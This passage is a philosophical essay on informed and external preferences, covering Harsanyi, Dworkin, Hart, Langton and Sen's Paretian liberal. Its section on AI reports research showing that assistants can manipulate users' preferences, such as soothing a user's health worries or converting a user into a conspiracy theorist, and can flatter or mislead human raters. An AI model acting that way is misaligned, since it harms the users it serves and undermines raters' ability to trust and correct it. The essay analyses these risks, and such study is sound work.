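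Defenders reply that the critics ask for too much precision. According to the same LessWrong post, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not exact, and Anton Tupa doubts that knowing what an experience feels like matters much to evaluating it. These replies work fairly well for the addict, because he doesn't have to rank every possible life and plenty of people have lived both of the lives he is choosing between. The objection is probably stronger for Peter's choice of career, because so many different lives could follow from it.

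Facts may also have different effects depending on how and in what order someone learns them. Loeb (1995) argues that Brandt's account does not capture the intuition that informed desires improve on uninformed ones, and blames a "causal approach" that all theories of this type share. These theories define informed desires as the ones a person would have as a result of being informed, and those desires may depend on how the information is presented as well as on its content. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard about survival than when they heard about mortality, though the probabilities were the same. An addict might likewise choose treatment if he first met people in recovery, and refuse it if he first watched somebody go through withdrawal.

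Harsanyi could say that a careful reasoner would notice when two descriptions amount to the same thing. That should resolve the survival-rate example, but careful reasoning might not cancel the effect of which scene the addict saw first. If the addict's answer still depends on the order after he has reflected on it, he probably has no single informed preference.

### Advice from a better-informed self

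Even a coherent informed self may want the wrong things for the actual person. An addict's informed self has no cravings and doesn't need a clinic, so copying its wants would not help the addict. Peter Railton's solution is to ask what the informed self would want the actual self to want. In this case, it would want the addict to want treatment. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, calls an informed self in this role an "Ideal Advisor".

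Harsanyi gets a similar result by describing preferences more precisely. James Griffin had described a man who dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. Harsanyi replies that the man has an informed preference for caviar with a trained palate and none for caviar without one. Similarly, a recovering alcoholic might have an informed preference for drinking wine if he could stop at one glass but, since he can't, for drinking none.

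Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the advisor can't want me to want something that would be irrational for me to want, so its advice is limited by what it could reliably convey to me. If nothing the addict could learn would give him good reason to trust a clinic, the advisor in Railton's test may not recommend it, however well the clinic works.

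Rosati also questions the advisor's authority. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* reports Rosati's argument that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. An addict who wants to be a reliable father has such an ideal, and most of his day-to-day motivations conflict with it. Beaulieu answers that the ideal is itself one of his motivations. That seems right for this man, but an addict who has given up hope of changing may have no such ideal for an advisor to work from.

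David Enoch asked in 2005 why we should correct a person's preferences if they determine what is good for him. We keep a watch's batteries charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and there would be no need to maintain the watch. Preferences that determine what is good for a person would likewise seem to need no correction.

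There is a good reason to correct Ron's preference for medicine B: he wants it only to get well, and the correction serves that goal. The same reasoning applies to an addict who has decided to quit, but not to one who simply likes the drug, knows the risks and hasn't decided to quit. Anyone who claims to know that second addict's deeper preference is probably applying a standard of their own.

### Who does the correcting

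Critics suspect that "informed preferences" is a polite name for paternalism. Harsanyi separates what is good for a person from what we may do about it. He would allow coercion to stop self-damaging behaviour only if the behaviour would do utterly intolerable damage to the person or serious damage to innocent bystanders. He thinks refusing to help is generally permissible. He has no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, but he has no right to stop the alcoholic from drinking by force. By this standard, an AI assistant could decline to order drugs for an addict but could not freeze the addict's bank account. The distinction is less clear if the assistant handles all of someone's shopping and money, since its refusal may then be as effective as force.

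In a note, Harsanyi makes the larger concession that nobody has direct access to the correct information, so anyone who estimates another person's informed preferences must rely on their own best information, which may contain errors. In practice, they estimate what the other person would want if that person shared their beliefs. Two doctors who disagree about a treatment could therefore attribute different informed preferences to the same addict. Judged by the addict's own information, his informed preferences are the same as his actual ones.

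This gives us a reason to tell people the facts and let them choose again, whenever there is time, before anyone acts on a guess about what they would have chosen. It doesn't refute the informed-preference account of what is good for someone.

### What a machine would need to know

Harsanyi suggests two ways to estimate a preference that nobody can observe. The first uses the person's own preferences. If an option has important advantages and no significant drawbacks by his own standards, but he doesn't know this, we can safely assume he would choose it if he did. The second uses the preferences of knowledgeable people. If most of them value something highly, a person who shows no interest in it would probably value it too if he knew more, unless something prevents him from enjoying it.

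A machine could use the first method for Ron but not for the addict, because both of the addict's options have serious drawbacks by his own standards. With the second method, the machine would consult former addicts, but the ones who are easy to find may mostly be people who recovered well, and recovery itself may have changed what they value. Relying on most people's preferences would also have led a machine to misjudge what Freud wanted.

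To do better, the machine would need:

- evidence about what the addict wants, kept apart from evidence about what he believes;
- reliable facts about the drug, the treatments and his own prospects;
- a prediction of how he would respond to those facts when calm;
- a rule for which of his conflicting judgements counts.

More data can help with the first three, although behaviour alone won't separate what a person wants from what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule a normative assumption. Harsanyi makes one when he treats an addict's request for medical help as a sign of their real preference and the next purchase of the drug as a lapse.

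Sometimes the machine could give people the facts and see what they choose. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, mention their earlier research, in which students' preferences about education rested partly on inaccurate folk theories and changed when the students were better informed. But a machine that informs people to discover their preferences also influences those preferences.

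### When the system changes what people want

Harsanyi thought he could avoid the problem of changing preferences by using only a person's present ones. This works for a single decision, but an AI assistant may act for someone over months, during which the person's preferences keep changing and the assistant can influence how they change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If the developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health rather than constantly encourage her to eat well, because she would find that more satisfying. She would then be content with a result that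 would have horrified her at the start.

The formal model adds to ordinary reinforcement learning a variable θ, which stands for the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the AI can change θ as well as the outside world, and the same event can get different scores under different values of θ. If no course of action scores highest under every θ the person could reach, the case is normatively ambiguous, and a designer has to choose which θ to use for scoring.

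Their simplest case is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob as he is now scores being shown it at −100. Once it has changed him, he scores it at +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores zero, and the system adds up his scores as he gives them at each moment. After n rounds of conspiracy content the total is

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The total is zero after two rounds and positive from the third onwards, so any system that plans at least three rounds ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be reversed. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average possible without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about, because the loss comes once and the gains continue. Shorter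 planning isn't a reliable fix, because some harms appear only later. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks at once but loses users' trust over time, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. These would have roughly the following results for an addict who wants to quit.

| Whose scores the system maximises | What could happen to the addict |
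|---|---|
| His own at each moment | It makes him a more contented addict |
| His own at the end | It talks him out of wanting to quit |
| His own at the start | It holds him to his first plan even if he has good reasons to revise it |
| Those he would have had without the system | It serves the wants that untreated addiction would have produced |
| His own at each moment, with no influence on his preferences allowed | It can't offer treatment that works by changing what he wants |
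| His own at the next moment only | It gets him the drug today |
| Those of one version of him that the designer picks | It pursues recovery, if the designer picked well |
| Every version's, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | It does nothing, if the craving version objects to treatment |

Carroll and colleagues compare standard chatbot training to the second row, since raters judge answers after reading them, and a model may gain from flattering or misleading the raters. Personalised assistants also tend to treat preferences as fixed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that these assistants take the user's currently inferred preferences as their target.

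Harsanyi's informed preference belongs in the seventh row, where even a well-chosen standard can go wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life if he had it. A system that served this ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, though each round would score −10 by his new preferences. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a worse case, in which you will prefer being single if you marry and prefer being married if you don't. Some addicts may be in this position, longing to be clean while they use and missing the drug when they stop. Telling such an addict what lies ahead won't reveal which preference to act on.

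Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences and try to regulate how. Their system estimates what makes a person's life go well, and may pursue it only within five constraints. It should avoid setting his short-term wants against his long-term values, and the person he becomes should be able to endorse how he got there. It must limit how far and how fast it shifts his preferences compared with some baseline, and it must not add to the factual errors they rest on. When it is unsure what he wants, it should keep his options open.

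Several of these would protect the addict from an assistant that soothed him until he no longer wished to quit. The endorsement test would not be enough alone, because an addict whom the system had persuaded might endorse everything, so the limit on influence has to cover that case. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how much influence to allow. They also concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline for measuring the system's influence in addiction, where intervening may be what preserves a person's agency. For education they suggest a human tutor as the comparison. The equivalent for an addict might be a good doctor, but somebody would have to decide what a good doctor does with a patient who doesn't want to quit. Their idea of a life going well also includes objective elements of human flourishing, which Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy would rule out as a separate standard.

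Their constraint on factual error explicitly does not cover moral disagreement. Suppose the addict's neighbour wants him jailed. As with the votes against the bar, learning the facts might correct the neighbour's false belief about addiction but leave disapproval or malice in place. Harsanyi grants that malicious preferences may well be "true" ones by his definition, and he removes them with a separate rule, which in the later paper covers all external preferences.

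## A segregated law school, banned pornography and double counting

Dworkin argued that a government adding up its citizens' preferences should leave out ones like the neighbour's wish to have the addict jailed. One of his main examples was a segregated law school.

### Two reasons to want a whites-only law school

In 1946 the University of Texas law school turned down Heman Sweatt because he was Black. He sued, and in 1950 the Supreme Court ordered the school to admit him. Dworkin discusses the case in *Taking Rights Seriously* because a utilitarian seems able to defend the school. If the best policy is the one that most satisfies people's preferences overall, segregation may be the best policy when enough white Texans want it strongly enough.

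In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) quotes Dworkin's analysis of why a white applicant might favour a colour bar. The applicant may have a personal preference for the bar because it improves his own chances of a place, and an external preference for it because he has contempt for Black people and dislikes seeing the races mix. Dworkin would count only the personal preference. That preference alone gives little support to segregation, because every place the bar secures for a white applicant is one that some Black applicant also wanted.

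Dworkin thought utilitarianism appeals to us mainly because it treats everyone's wishes equally. Once external preferences count, a person's chances depend on how much other people respect or like him, as well as on how many of them want the same place. He called this a form of double counting. His objection also applies to preferences based on affection. In Chang's example, a white man is glad when Black people succeed but gladder when white people do, because he identifies more easily with white people.

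### The weights hidden in a sum

A little algebra shows what the complaint amounts to. Let pᵢ measure how well things go for person i by his own personal preferences. Let cᵢⱼ measure how much person i cares about how things go for person j: positive for affection, negative for ill will and zero for indifference. Person i's overall utility is then

uᵢ = pᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ·pⱼ

where the sum runs over everybody else. If we add up all the utilities with equal weights, as Harsanyi's formula allows, and collect the terms that contain each person's own interests, we get

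W = Σⱼ (1 + Σᵢ cᵢⱼ)·pⱼ

So person j's interests get a weight of 1 plus the sum of everyone else's feelings about him. If two others like him at 0.5 each, his weight is 2, and a benefit to him counts as much as the same benefit to two people whom nobody else likes or dislikes. If three others dislike him at −0.4 each, his weight is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. When he gains 10, the other three lose 4 each, so the total falls by 2. A planner who maximized the total would therefore have a reason to make him worse off. Wanting something more wouldn't help him, because the stronger his wish, the more granting it lowers the total.

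At the law school, much weaker feelings would change the outcome. Suppose the last place is worth 10 to a Black applicant and 8 to his white rival. If only personal preferences count, the Black applicant gets it. If 30 white residents each feel slight ill will toward him, at −0.01, his weight drops to 0.7, his claim counts for 7, and his rival gets the place. The result is the same if the residents feel nothing about him but are each slightly fond of the rival, at 0.01. The rival's weight is then 1.3 and his claim counts for 10.4. Either feeling can deprive the Black applicant of the place, which helps to explain why Dworkin removes both.

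The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism against examples like these by calling them unrealistic. No actual Nazi, he said, wanted Jews gone so intensely that the wish would outweigh their suffering. Chang replies that the wish need not be intense if there are enough Nazis and few enough victims. The formula supports this, since 3,000 people with a feeling of only −0.001 each would give someone a weight of −2. Sen and Williams mention the compromise of counting external preferences at a reduced rate, but if we halved every c, a crowd twice the size would have the same effect. Chang concludes that a liberal theory has to exclude external preferences completely.

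The sums grow even faster when people care about each other's overall satisfaction, including their external preferences. Suppose two friends each give a weight of 0.5 to the other's u instead of the other's p. Then u₁ = p₁ + 0.5u₂ and u₂ = p₂ + 0.5u₁, and adding the two equations gives u₁ + u₂ = 2(p₁ + p₂). Each friend's interests now have a weight of 2 instead of the 1.5 given by the simpler formula, because each is pleased that the other is pleased. Chang cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who wanted to exclude concern for others' welfare from social evaluation to avoid what he called "double or rather multiple counting".

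An AI system that inferred each person's u from their choices and added the results would apply these weights even if its designers had meant to treat everyone equally and nobody had entered a number for how popular each person was.

Disapproval, by contrast, is directed at a practice, so it doesn't grow with the benefit people get from it. A man who thinks drinking wrong may have nothing against the drinkers, and may be delighted if they find happiness in something else. Suppose one man does something in private that is worth 10 to him, and 30 neighbours object to it at 0.5 each. The total is 10 − 15 = −5, so a town that followed the sum would stop him. With 19 objectors the total would be +0.5 and he could carry on. He could also carry on against all 30 if the practice were worth 16 to him. Unlike the man with a negative weight, he can outweigh his neighbours' objections if he wants the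 practice enough, but how much he has to want it depends on how many people think it wrong.

It's hard to call this double counting. His interests enter the sum once, the neighbours' objections enter once each, and no one's preferences include anyone else's. Dworkin acknowledges that he applied the phrase only to some of his examples. He needs another argument to exclude disapproval.

### Hart and Baker on undercounting

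The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart denied that anyone gets counted twice, even where one person's preferences do incorporate another's. In 1979 he argued that Dworkin's filter instead undercounts the people who hold external preferences, because it discards something they want. C. Edwin Baker, a law professor, had made much the same point a year earlier and called it "half counting". If a mother wants a university place for her daughter more than anything for herself, a calculation that excludes external preferences ignores her strongest wish while supposedly treating her as an equal.

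Dworkin answers that Hart would have a point if people were casting votes. Someone who uses his only vote on a friend has none left, so he loses his equal share of power if officials discard it. Preferences aren't limited in this way, because a man who wants things for himself and also wants his friend to succeed can report both without the second weakening the first. If officials ignore the second, he still has as much say over his own life as a man with no friends.

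Whether this answer works depends on how the calculation is scaled. In the formula above, an affectionate man gives his own interests a weight of 1 and his friend's an extra 0.5, so removing the 0.5 doesn't reduce the weight on his own interests. But suppose the calculation gives each person a total weight of 1 to spread over everything he cares about, and he divides it equally between himself and his friend. If we remove the friend's half, he has half the influence of a selfish man, and Hart is right. We could add the missing half to his personal preferences, but then we'd be treating him as more selfish than he is. A rater's choice between two chatbot answers is closer to a vote than to Dworkin's open-ended list of preferences, since discarding it discards everything the rater said about that pair.

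Hart and Dworkin also disagree about what should have equal weight. Hart, like Baker, thinks it should be each person's whole set of preferences, so each u counts once, while Dworkin thinks it should be each person's own life, so each p counts once. A single sum can do both only if other people's affection and ill will toward each person cancel out. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle this, because it leaves open what belongs in u. Chang, who accepts Dworkin's distinction, grants that the phrase "double counting" begs the question, since external preferences look like extra counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count.

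Dworkin conceded most of this. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* he still thought the description fair, but said it was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it". He then gave the argument at length.

### Can a utilitarian be neutral about Nazism?

Dworkin imagines a community that includes a woman called Sarah. If the constitution said that Sarah's preferences count twice, nobody would think it treated people as equals. Now suppose the constitution is neutral, but many people love Sarah and strongly want her preferences to count twice. They are disappointed when she gets only an ordinary share, so a utilitarian who counts their disappointment will give her more. She ends up with roughly what the unequal constitution would have given her.

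A utilitarian has an obvious reply. He doesn't agree with Sarah's admirers that she matters more than other people. He only notices that they want something, as he would notice a wish for better roads. Dworkin thinks this misses a deeper inconsistency, and he uses a harsher example to bring it out. A Nazi in the community wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. The argument against counting his wish has four steps:

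1. The utilitarian's case for satisfying as many preferences as possible is that nobody is more entitled than anyone else to have his preferences satisfied.
2. Anyone who holds a political theory must think that theories contradicting it are false.
3. The Nazi's wish expresses a theory that contradicts the utilitarian's case, so the utilitarian must think that justice requires officials to oppose it.
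4. Officials who count the wish must try to satisfy it as energetically as any other. They can't have a duty to defeat it and a duty to satisfy it.

Most preferences don't raise this problem. A utilitarian can be neutral between someone who wants to read poetry and someone who wants to play push-pin (a children's game that Jeremy Bentham famously compared with poetry), because nothing in his theory of justice favours either. But he can't be neutral between his own theory and the Nazi's. Dworkin says that even the cheerful preferences of Sarah's admirers compete with the utilitarian's principle, whether they think she has a birthright to special treatment or are merely fond of her.

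Dworkin allows that utilitarians could avoid contradiction by proposing their theory only as a method for choosing a constitution among people who disagree about justice. The Nazi's wish would then count alongside everyone else's, because the method would be neutral about which constitution is just. But most utilitarians also want their theory to determine what is just.

Critics attack the last step. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) doubts that there is a contradiction even if the Nazi wins the count. Officials would then be applying his theory because it satisfied the most preferences, which is a utilitarian reason, and they would still be rejecting his claim that it is right whatever people prefer. Chang also thinks Dworkin overstates his case. A utilitarian can call a rival theory false, try to talk people out of it, and still believe that he must count their wishes for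 as long as they hold it. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell take this kind of position when they criticise theories of fairness but count people's "tastes for fairness" like any other taste.

The critics are probably right that this isn't a logical contradiction. But counting such wishes still has a drawback, which Chang describes well. Officials would make some people's lives worse to satisfy a theory that the officials themselves think is false, because the theory is popular. They would spend part of their time polling people on questions of justice, and their best policy would change whenever a bad argument caught on.

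It is also unclear how far the argument applies beyond Nazis. Dworkin extends it to disapproval. He says a neutral utilitarian rejects the idea that some ambitions people have for their own lives should have less claim on resources and freedom than others, and so can't count the wishes of people who think a neighbour's sexual tastes degrading. But a woman may think pornography wrong for everyone, herself included, without believing that anybody matters less. Baker would exclude external preferences only when they deny people's equal worth, so her objection would presumably count. Dworkin's test excludes it because it implies that some ways of life are worse than others.

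Under either test, officials sometimes have to disregard a prejudice even though it has real effects. A Florida court took a child away from her divorced mother, who had married a man of another race, partly because the child might suffer from other people's prejudice. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984). It accepted that private biases may be beyond the law's reach but held that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

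### The right to moral independence

Dworkin wrote the pornography essay about a British government committee chaired by Bernard Williams. In 1979 the committee recommended that the law leave adults free to use most pornography in private but restrict its sale and public display. It argued that people can't know in advance which social and moral developments will prove valuable, so the law should protect the free expression through which they find out. Dworkin liked the committee's conclusions but rejected its reasoning. He argued that if nobody knows what helps people flourish, then nobody knows that banning pornography wouldn't help, and a majority that wants to try a ban can appeal to the same uncertainty.

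The committee also said that the law can't coerce people just because the bare thought of what they do upsets others, since this would leave no substantive liberty. Dworkin replies that this doesn't follow, because the proposal is to count such distress along with everything else. The distress would decide the matter only when enough people felt it strongly enough. The man with 19 objecting neighbours would therefore keep his liberty, but Dworkin thinks we need a right to protect the man with 30.

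Dworkin calls rights trumps, meaning that if someone has a right to do something, officials must not stop him merely because stopping him would make the community better off overall. The right to moral independence is a right not to lose out, in goods, opportunities or legal freedoms, just because officials or fellow citizens think one's ideas about how to live are ignoble or wrong. The companion right to political independence protects people from losing out because others think they deserve less or simply care less about them. It would protect Jews from the Nazi's wish, and everyone other than Sarah from her admirers' wishes.

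The right to moral independence limits the reasons a government may act on, so whether the government may impose a restriction depends on why it wants to.

| Reason for restricting pornography | Does the right permit it? |
|---|---|
| It degrades the people who read it | No, even if this is true |
| Most people think it degrading, and the thought of others reading it upsets them | No |
| Good evidence shows that it causes violent crime or keeps people away from work | Yes |
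| People don't want to see it on the way to the grocer | Yes, if the restriction does readers no serious damage |
| People who buy it ought to feel embarrassed | No |

Dworkin illustrates the third row with a hypothetical in which all arousing literature causes crime, including Shakespeare and the Bible, and a government bans pornography but allows Shakespeare and the Bible because of their literary value. This wouldn't violate the right, since the government would be judging the books, not the character of their readers. He adds that officials might use a judgement about books to hide one about readers, and that a careful society might therefore forbid them to make either.

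The fourth row is harder because of the mixed motives described earlier. A father who objects to a pornographic billboard may be thinking of his children and also despise the people who buy the magazines. Dworkin had met this difficulty in the law school case. As Riley recounts in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism* (2008), Dworkin thought that personal and external preferences are sometimes "inextricably tied together", so that a prejudiced person's wishes about his own life are thoroughly shaped by the prejudice. A white student's wish for classmates he feels comfortable with may be an example.

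Dworkin considers two rules for such cases. One treats every mixed attitude as tainted and permits no regulation based on it. The other lets mixed attitudes justify a restriction that doesn't seriously damage the people it restricts. He chooses the second for public display because either counting or ignoring the father's objection risks unfairness. If the law counts it, the law may be enforcing his contempt, but if the law ignores it, he loses some control over an important part of his own and his children's lives.

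He then estimates the damage to readers from a scheme that confines shops to certain districts, bans indecent advertisements in public places and requires warnings at the door. The inconvenience isn't serious if people travel no further than they would for diamonds or second-hand books. Prices would probably rise only a little. Whether embarrassment counts against a rule depends on whether it is the rule's purpose or a side effect. A law requiring pornography to be posted without plain brown wrappers would violate the right, because its point would be to embarrass people. So would a law forbidding the shops to sell anything else, which would stop a shy customer from buying an umbrella there as cover. But the government has no general duty to keep people's visits to the shop secret.

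This approach has the practical advantage that it doesn't require knowing people's motives. Dworkin noted in *Taking Rights Seriously* that voting reveals people's overall preferences and can't separate the personal part from the external part. A constitution can instead protect certain choices, such as what to read or whom to sleep with, from majority decisions that would probably depend on disapproval. The designers of an AI system could likewise prevent the sum of people's preferences from deciding certain choices, though they would have to predict which choices need protecting. Rights like these can conflict with the Pareto principle, as Amartya Sen showed with an example about reading a book.

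### Voting for justice without counting votes for it

Hart thought that excluding external preferences would condemn some good laws. When Parliament legalised sex between men in England in 1967, he suggested, the votes of heterosexual liberals with no personal stake decided the outcome. Their preferences were external too, so if it is wrong to count the preferences of people who disapprove of homosexuality, it would seem wrong to count theirs.

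Dworkin replies that people should vote for what they think is just. A democracy in which everyone voted only in their own interest could hardly have foreign aid or conservation for later generations. But he objects to treating the number of people who hold a moral opinion as evidence for it. The reformers of the 1960s could argue that the law treated homosexuals unjustly. That argument would have been just as good if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed with it, although Parliament would not have acted.

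Gerald Dworkin (1990), in *Equal Respect and the Enforcement of Morality*, accepts that this answers part of the objection, but he thinks it is often legitimate to decide policy by counting opinions about fairness. If most people think a certain tax is fair, that seems a decent reason to adopt it. He also asks whether Ronald Dworkin's principle allows elections in which a candidate loses because voters dislike him. Finally, he cites the legal scholar John Ely's observation that a utilitarian government would have to ignore the wishes of its utilitarian citizens, because a citizen who votes on utilitarian grounds bases his vote on everybody's preferences, which makes his own preference external.

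The tax example seems to me the strongest. Perhaps it differs from a ban on pornography because people need some way to agree on a tax, and every tax burdens somebody, whereas nobody has to decide for the whole community what its members read at home. Counting opinions would then be acceptable only for joint decisions that a community can't avoid. That is less than a utilitarian wants but more than Dworkin's principle seems to permit.

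Hart also complained that Dworkin was describing an attack on liberty as an attack on equality. He said that on Dworkin's account, a tyrant who had banned one religion could cure the injustice by banning them all. Dworkin answered that we don't need the idea of rights to condemn such a tyrant, because nobody could plausibly claim that the ban makes the community better off. In Dworkin's view, we need rights when a decision that hurts some people does seem to benefit the community overall. The people it hurts will then naturally complain that the calculation counted their losses in the wrong way, which is a complaint about equality.

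### When people's convictions are about their own lives

Others object to the filter because they think people's preferences deserve respect whatever they are about. Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for him. If so, it seems arbitrary to stop applying the test when he wants something for someone else. The mother's life goes better, by her own standards, when her daughter gets the university place. Eric Rakowski, another legal philosopher whom Chang discusses, says that a utilitarian who excludes external preferences abandons the idea that motivated the theory.

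Chang answers that there is more than one such idea. Some utilitarians start from what self-interested people would choose if they didn't know their own desires and abilities. Such people would presumably want all their preferences to count, since any of them might turn out to care deeply about others. Other utilitarians start from an impartial observer who has equal concern for everyone, and this observer has a reason to set aside wishes that some people get more concern than others. So utilitarians disagree about the filter because they disagree about why we should add up preferences at all.

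Chang keeps Dworkin's distinction but thinks Dworkin's reasons for it cover too little and too much. They cover too little because the Nazi argument works only against preferences that express a rival theory of justice. A man who simply feels more for people who look like him is reporting a taste, like a taste for music, and has no theory. Dworkin says that fondness for Sarah competes with utilitarianism just as a theory about her would, but Chang doesn't see how a feeling can contradict a theory. Chang would exclude the man's partiality because it conflicts with the impartial concern for everyone that makes utilitarianism attractive.

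Dworkin's exclusions cover too much because he also excludes personal preferences that grow out of moral ones. For example, he excludes a person's preference for having less of a good on condition that other people have more, which he calls parasitic on an external preference. Chang illustrates the problem with an environmentalist who recycles. Suppose sorting her rubbish takes 3 units of effort and gives her 5 units of satisfaction because she thinks it right. If officials ignore the satisfaction, they see a loss of 3 and have a reason to discourage her from recycling, even by force if that took few enough resources. Kaplow and Shavell give a similar example of two opera singers. One sings for the money, while the other wouldn't sing for the money alone but loves to please an audience. If pleasure in other people's pleasure doesn't count, the second singer shouldn't perform.

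Dworkin surely didn't want any of this, and Chang proposes a simple repair: officials should count people's moral convictions about how to live their own lives, but not their moral wishes about how others live. The environmentalist's preference to recycle counts, but not her wish that her neighbour be made to recycle because it is virtuous. (If the neighbour's rubbish ends up in her river, her objection to that is a personal preference.) Similarly, if a man avoids pornography on moral grounds, officials should count his preference not to see it in the street, but not his wish that nobody read it.

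The repair still excludes the mother's wish, because it is about her daughter's life, and counts only the daughter's own wish for the place. In many cases this does little harm, because a child who wants a place at university will have that wish counted. It matters more when the person concerned can't speak for himself. A baby has few preferences about his medical care, and his parents' external preferences may be the best evidence of what would be good for him. Officials could use them as evidence of the baby's interests without also counting them as interests of the parents.

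Another difficulty is that Dworkin never says exactly what counts as a good or opportunity for oneself. If living in a town without pornography is a good, then the wish to ban it becomes a personal preference and the filter doesn't remove it. Chang suggests that Dworkin must mean something narrower, perhaps a person's own sensory or physical experiences. But that would wrongly classify many ordinary ambitions as external preferences, such as the wish to have written a good book.

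### Langton and the preferences of pornography's readers

Dworkin assumed that the suspect preferences belonged to the people who want to restrict pornography. In a 1990 article, *Whose Right? Ronald Dworkin, Women, and Pornographers*, the philosopher Rae Langton applied Dworkin's test to both sides and reached the opposite conclusion.

Her first point is that a government could restrict some pornography because it lowers women's standing and leads men to treat them worse. Such a ban needn't rest on a judgment that its readers are bad people, just as affirmative action at a law school needn't rest on contempt for the white applicants who lose places. Dworkin had defended affirmative action on the ground that it needn't involve such contempt, so he can't reject every ban as a violation of moral independence.

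Her second point concerns the utilitarian case for permitting pornography, which counts its readers' enjoyment. If some readers enjoy it because they think women are inferior, their preference depends on an external one, like the white student's preference about classmates, and Dworkin's argument requires us to leave that preference out. If the case for permission fails without it, women would have a right against the permissive policy, and that right would trump the policy's benefits to everyone else.

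The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pornography and Censorship* lists Langton among writers who argue that liberal commitments to equality and autonomy may support restricting violent or degrading pornography. Catharine MacKinnon had argued from equality earlier. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, she objected that Ronald Dworkin had called the argument new in his 1993 review of her book *Only Words*, although she and Andrea Dworkin had put it into an ordinance in 1983.

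Langton's first point depends largely on evidence. The right Dworkin defends already permits restrictions to prevent proven harm, but he thought nobody had proved any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that liberals on the two sides disagree about the facts, what counts as harm, how direct a cause must be, and how much harm justifies coercion. If damage to women's social standing counts as harm, a government may need less evidence to justify restrictions than if only assaults count.

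Langton's second point depends on what readers enjoy and why, and the coarse vocabulary that troubled Dworkin is as much a problem for her as for him. A reader may be unable to separate desire from contempt, just as the father at the billboard cannot separate his hopes for his children from his scorn for the customers. Dworkin's rule for mixed motives does not settle the matter either, because it protects people from serious damage by a restriction, while Langton is concerned about the damage that women may suffer without one.

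## Two readers, one book and the right to choose for oneself

Dworkin's rights protect a reader from a majority that dislikes what he reads. They are harder to defend when the reader would prefer an outcome in which he doesn't get his book. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) begins with the common complaint that majority voting is illiberal, because you should be able to have pink walls even if most of the community would prefer white ones. Sen showed that even a unanimous preference, which leaves no minority to protect, can conflict with people's right to choose for themselves.

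### How two rights and one agreement form a cycle

His example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a sexually explicit novel. The prude doesn't want to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have the other man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would enjoy the prude's shock at reading it even more.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | No one reads | The prude reads | The lewd man reads |
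| The lewd man | The prude reads | The lewd man reads | No one reads |

Suppose each man has the right to decide about his own reading. We can then compare the outcomes in pairs:

1. "The lewd man reads" and "no one reads" differ only in what the lewd man does. He wants to read, so "the lewd man reads" ranks higher.
2. "No one reads" and "the prude reads" differ only in what the prude does. He doesn't want to read, so "no one reads" ranks higher.
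3. Both men prefer "the prude reads" to "the lewd man reads". By the Pareto principle, "the prude reads" ranks higher.

The ranking goes round in a circle, so whichever outcome we pick, another one is better.

Sen's theorem states that no rule for ranking outcomes can meet four conditions at once. Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a set of slides named after Sen's article, sets them out roughly as follows:

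- The rule works for every possible combination of consistent individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- The rule respects the Pareto principle.
- At least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes that their own preference settles, whichever way it goes (minimal liberalism).
- Whichever outcomes are available, at least one of them is as good as all the rest, which excludes cycles.

To prove this, suppose Carol's preference settles x against y and Dan's settles z against w. If these are the same pair, the rule gives contradictory rankings as soon as they disagree. If the pairs share one outcome, we can give Carol and Dan rankings like those of the two readers. If they share none, let Carol rank the outcomes w, x, y, z from best to worst and Dan rank them y, z, w, x. Carol's right puts x above y and Dan's puts z above w. Both of them prefer w to x and y to z, so w is above x, x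 above y, y above z, and z above w.

Dropping the last condition doesn't help much. A rule could then choose between any two outcomes, but someone still has to choose among all three, and the remaining conditions rule out every one. The lewd man's right excludes "no one reads", the prude's right excludes "the prude reads", and the Pareto principle excludes "the lewd man reads".

### Counting only what each man wants for himself

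If we apply Dworkin's filter, the cycle disappears. The prude now cares only about avoiding the book, so he is indifferent between "no one reads" and "the lewd man reads", and likes both better than reading it himself. The lewd man cares only about getting the book, so he ranks his own reading first and is indifferent between the other two. Both men now rank "the lewd man reads" above "the prude reads", which reverses the Pareto ranking of those two outcomes. All three outcomes can now be ranked from best to worst: the lewd man reads, no one reads, the prude reads.

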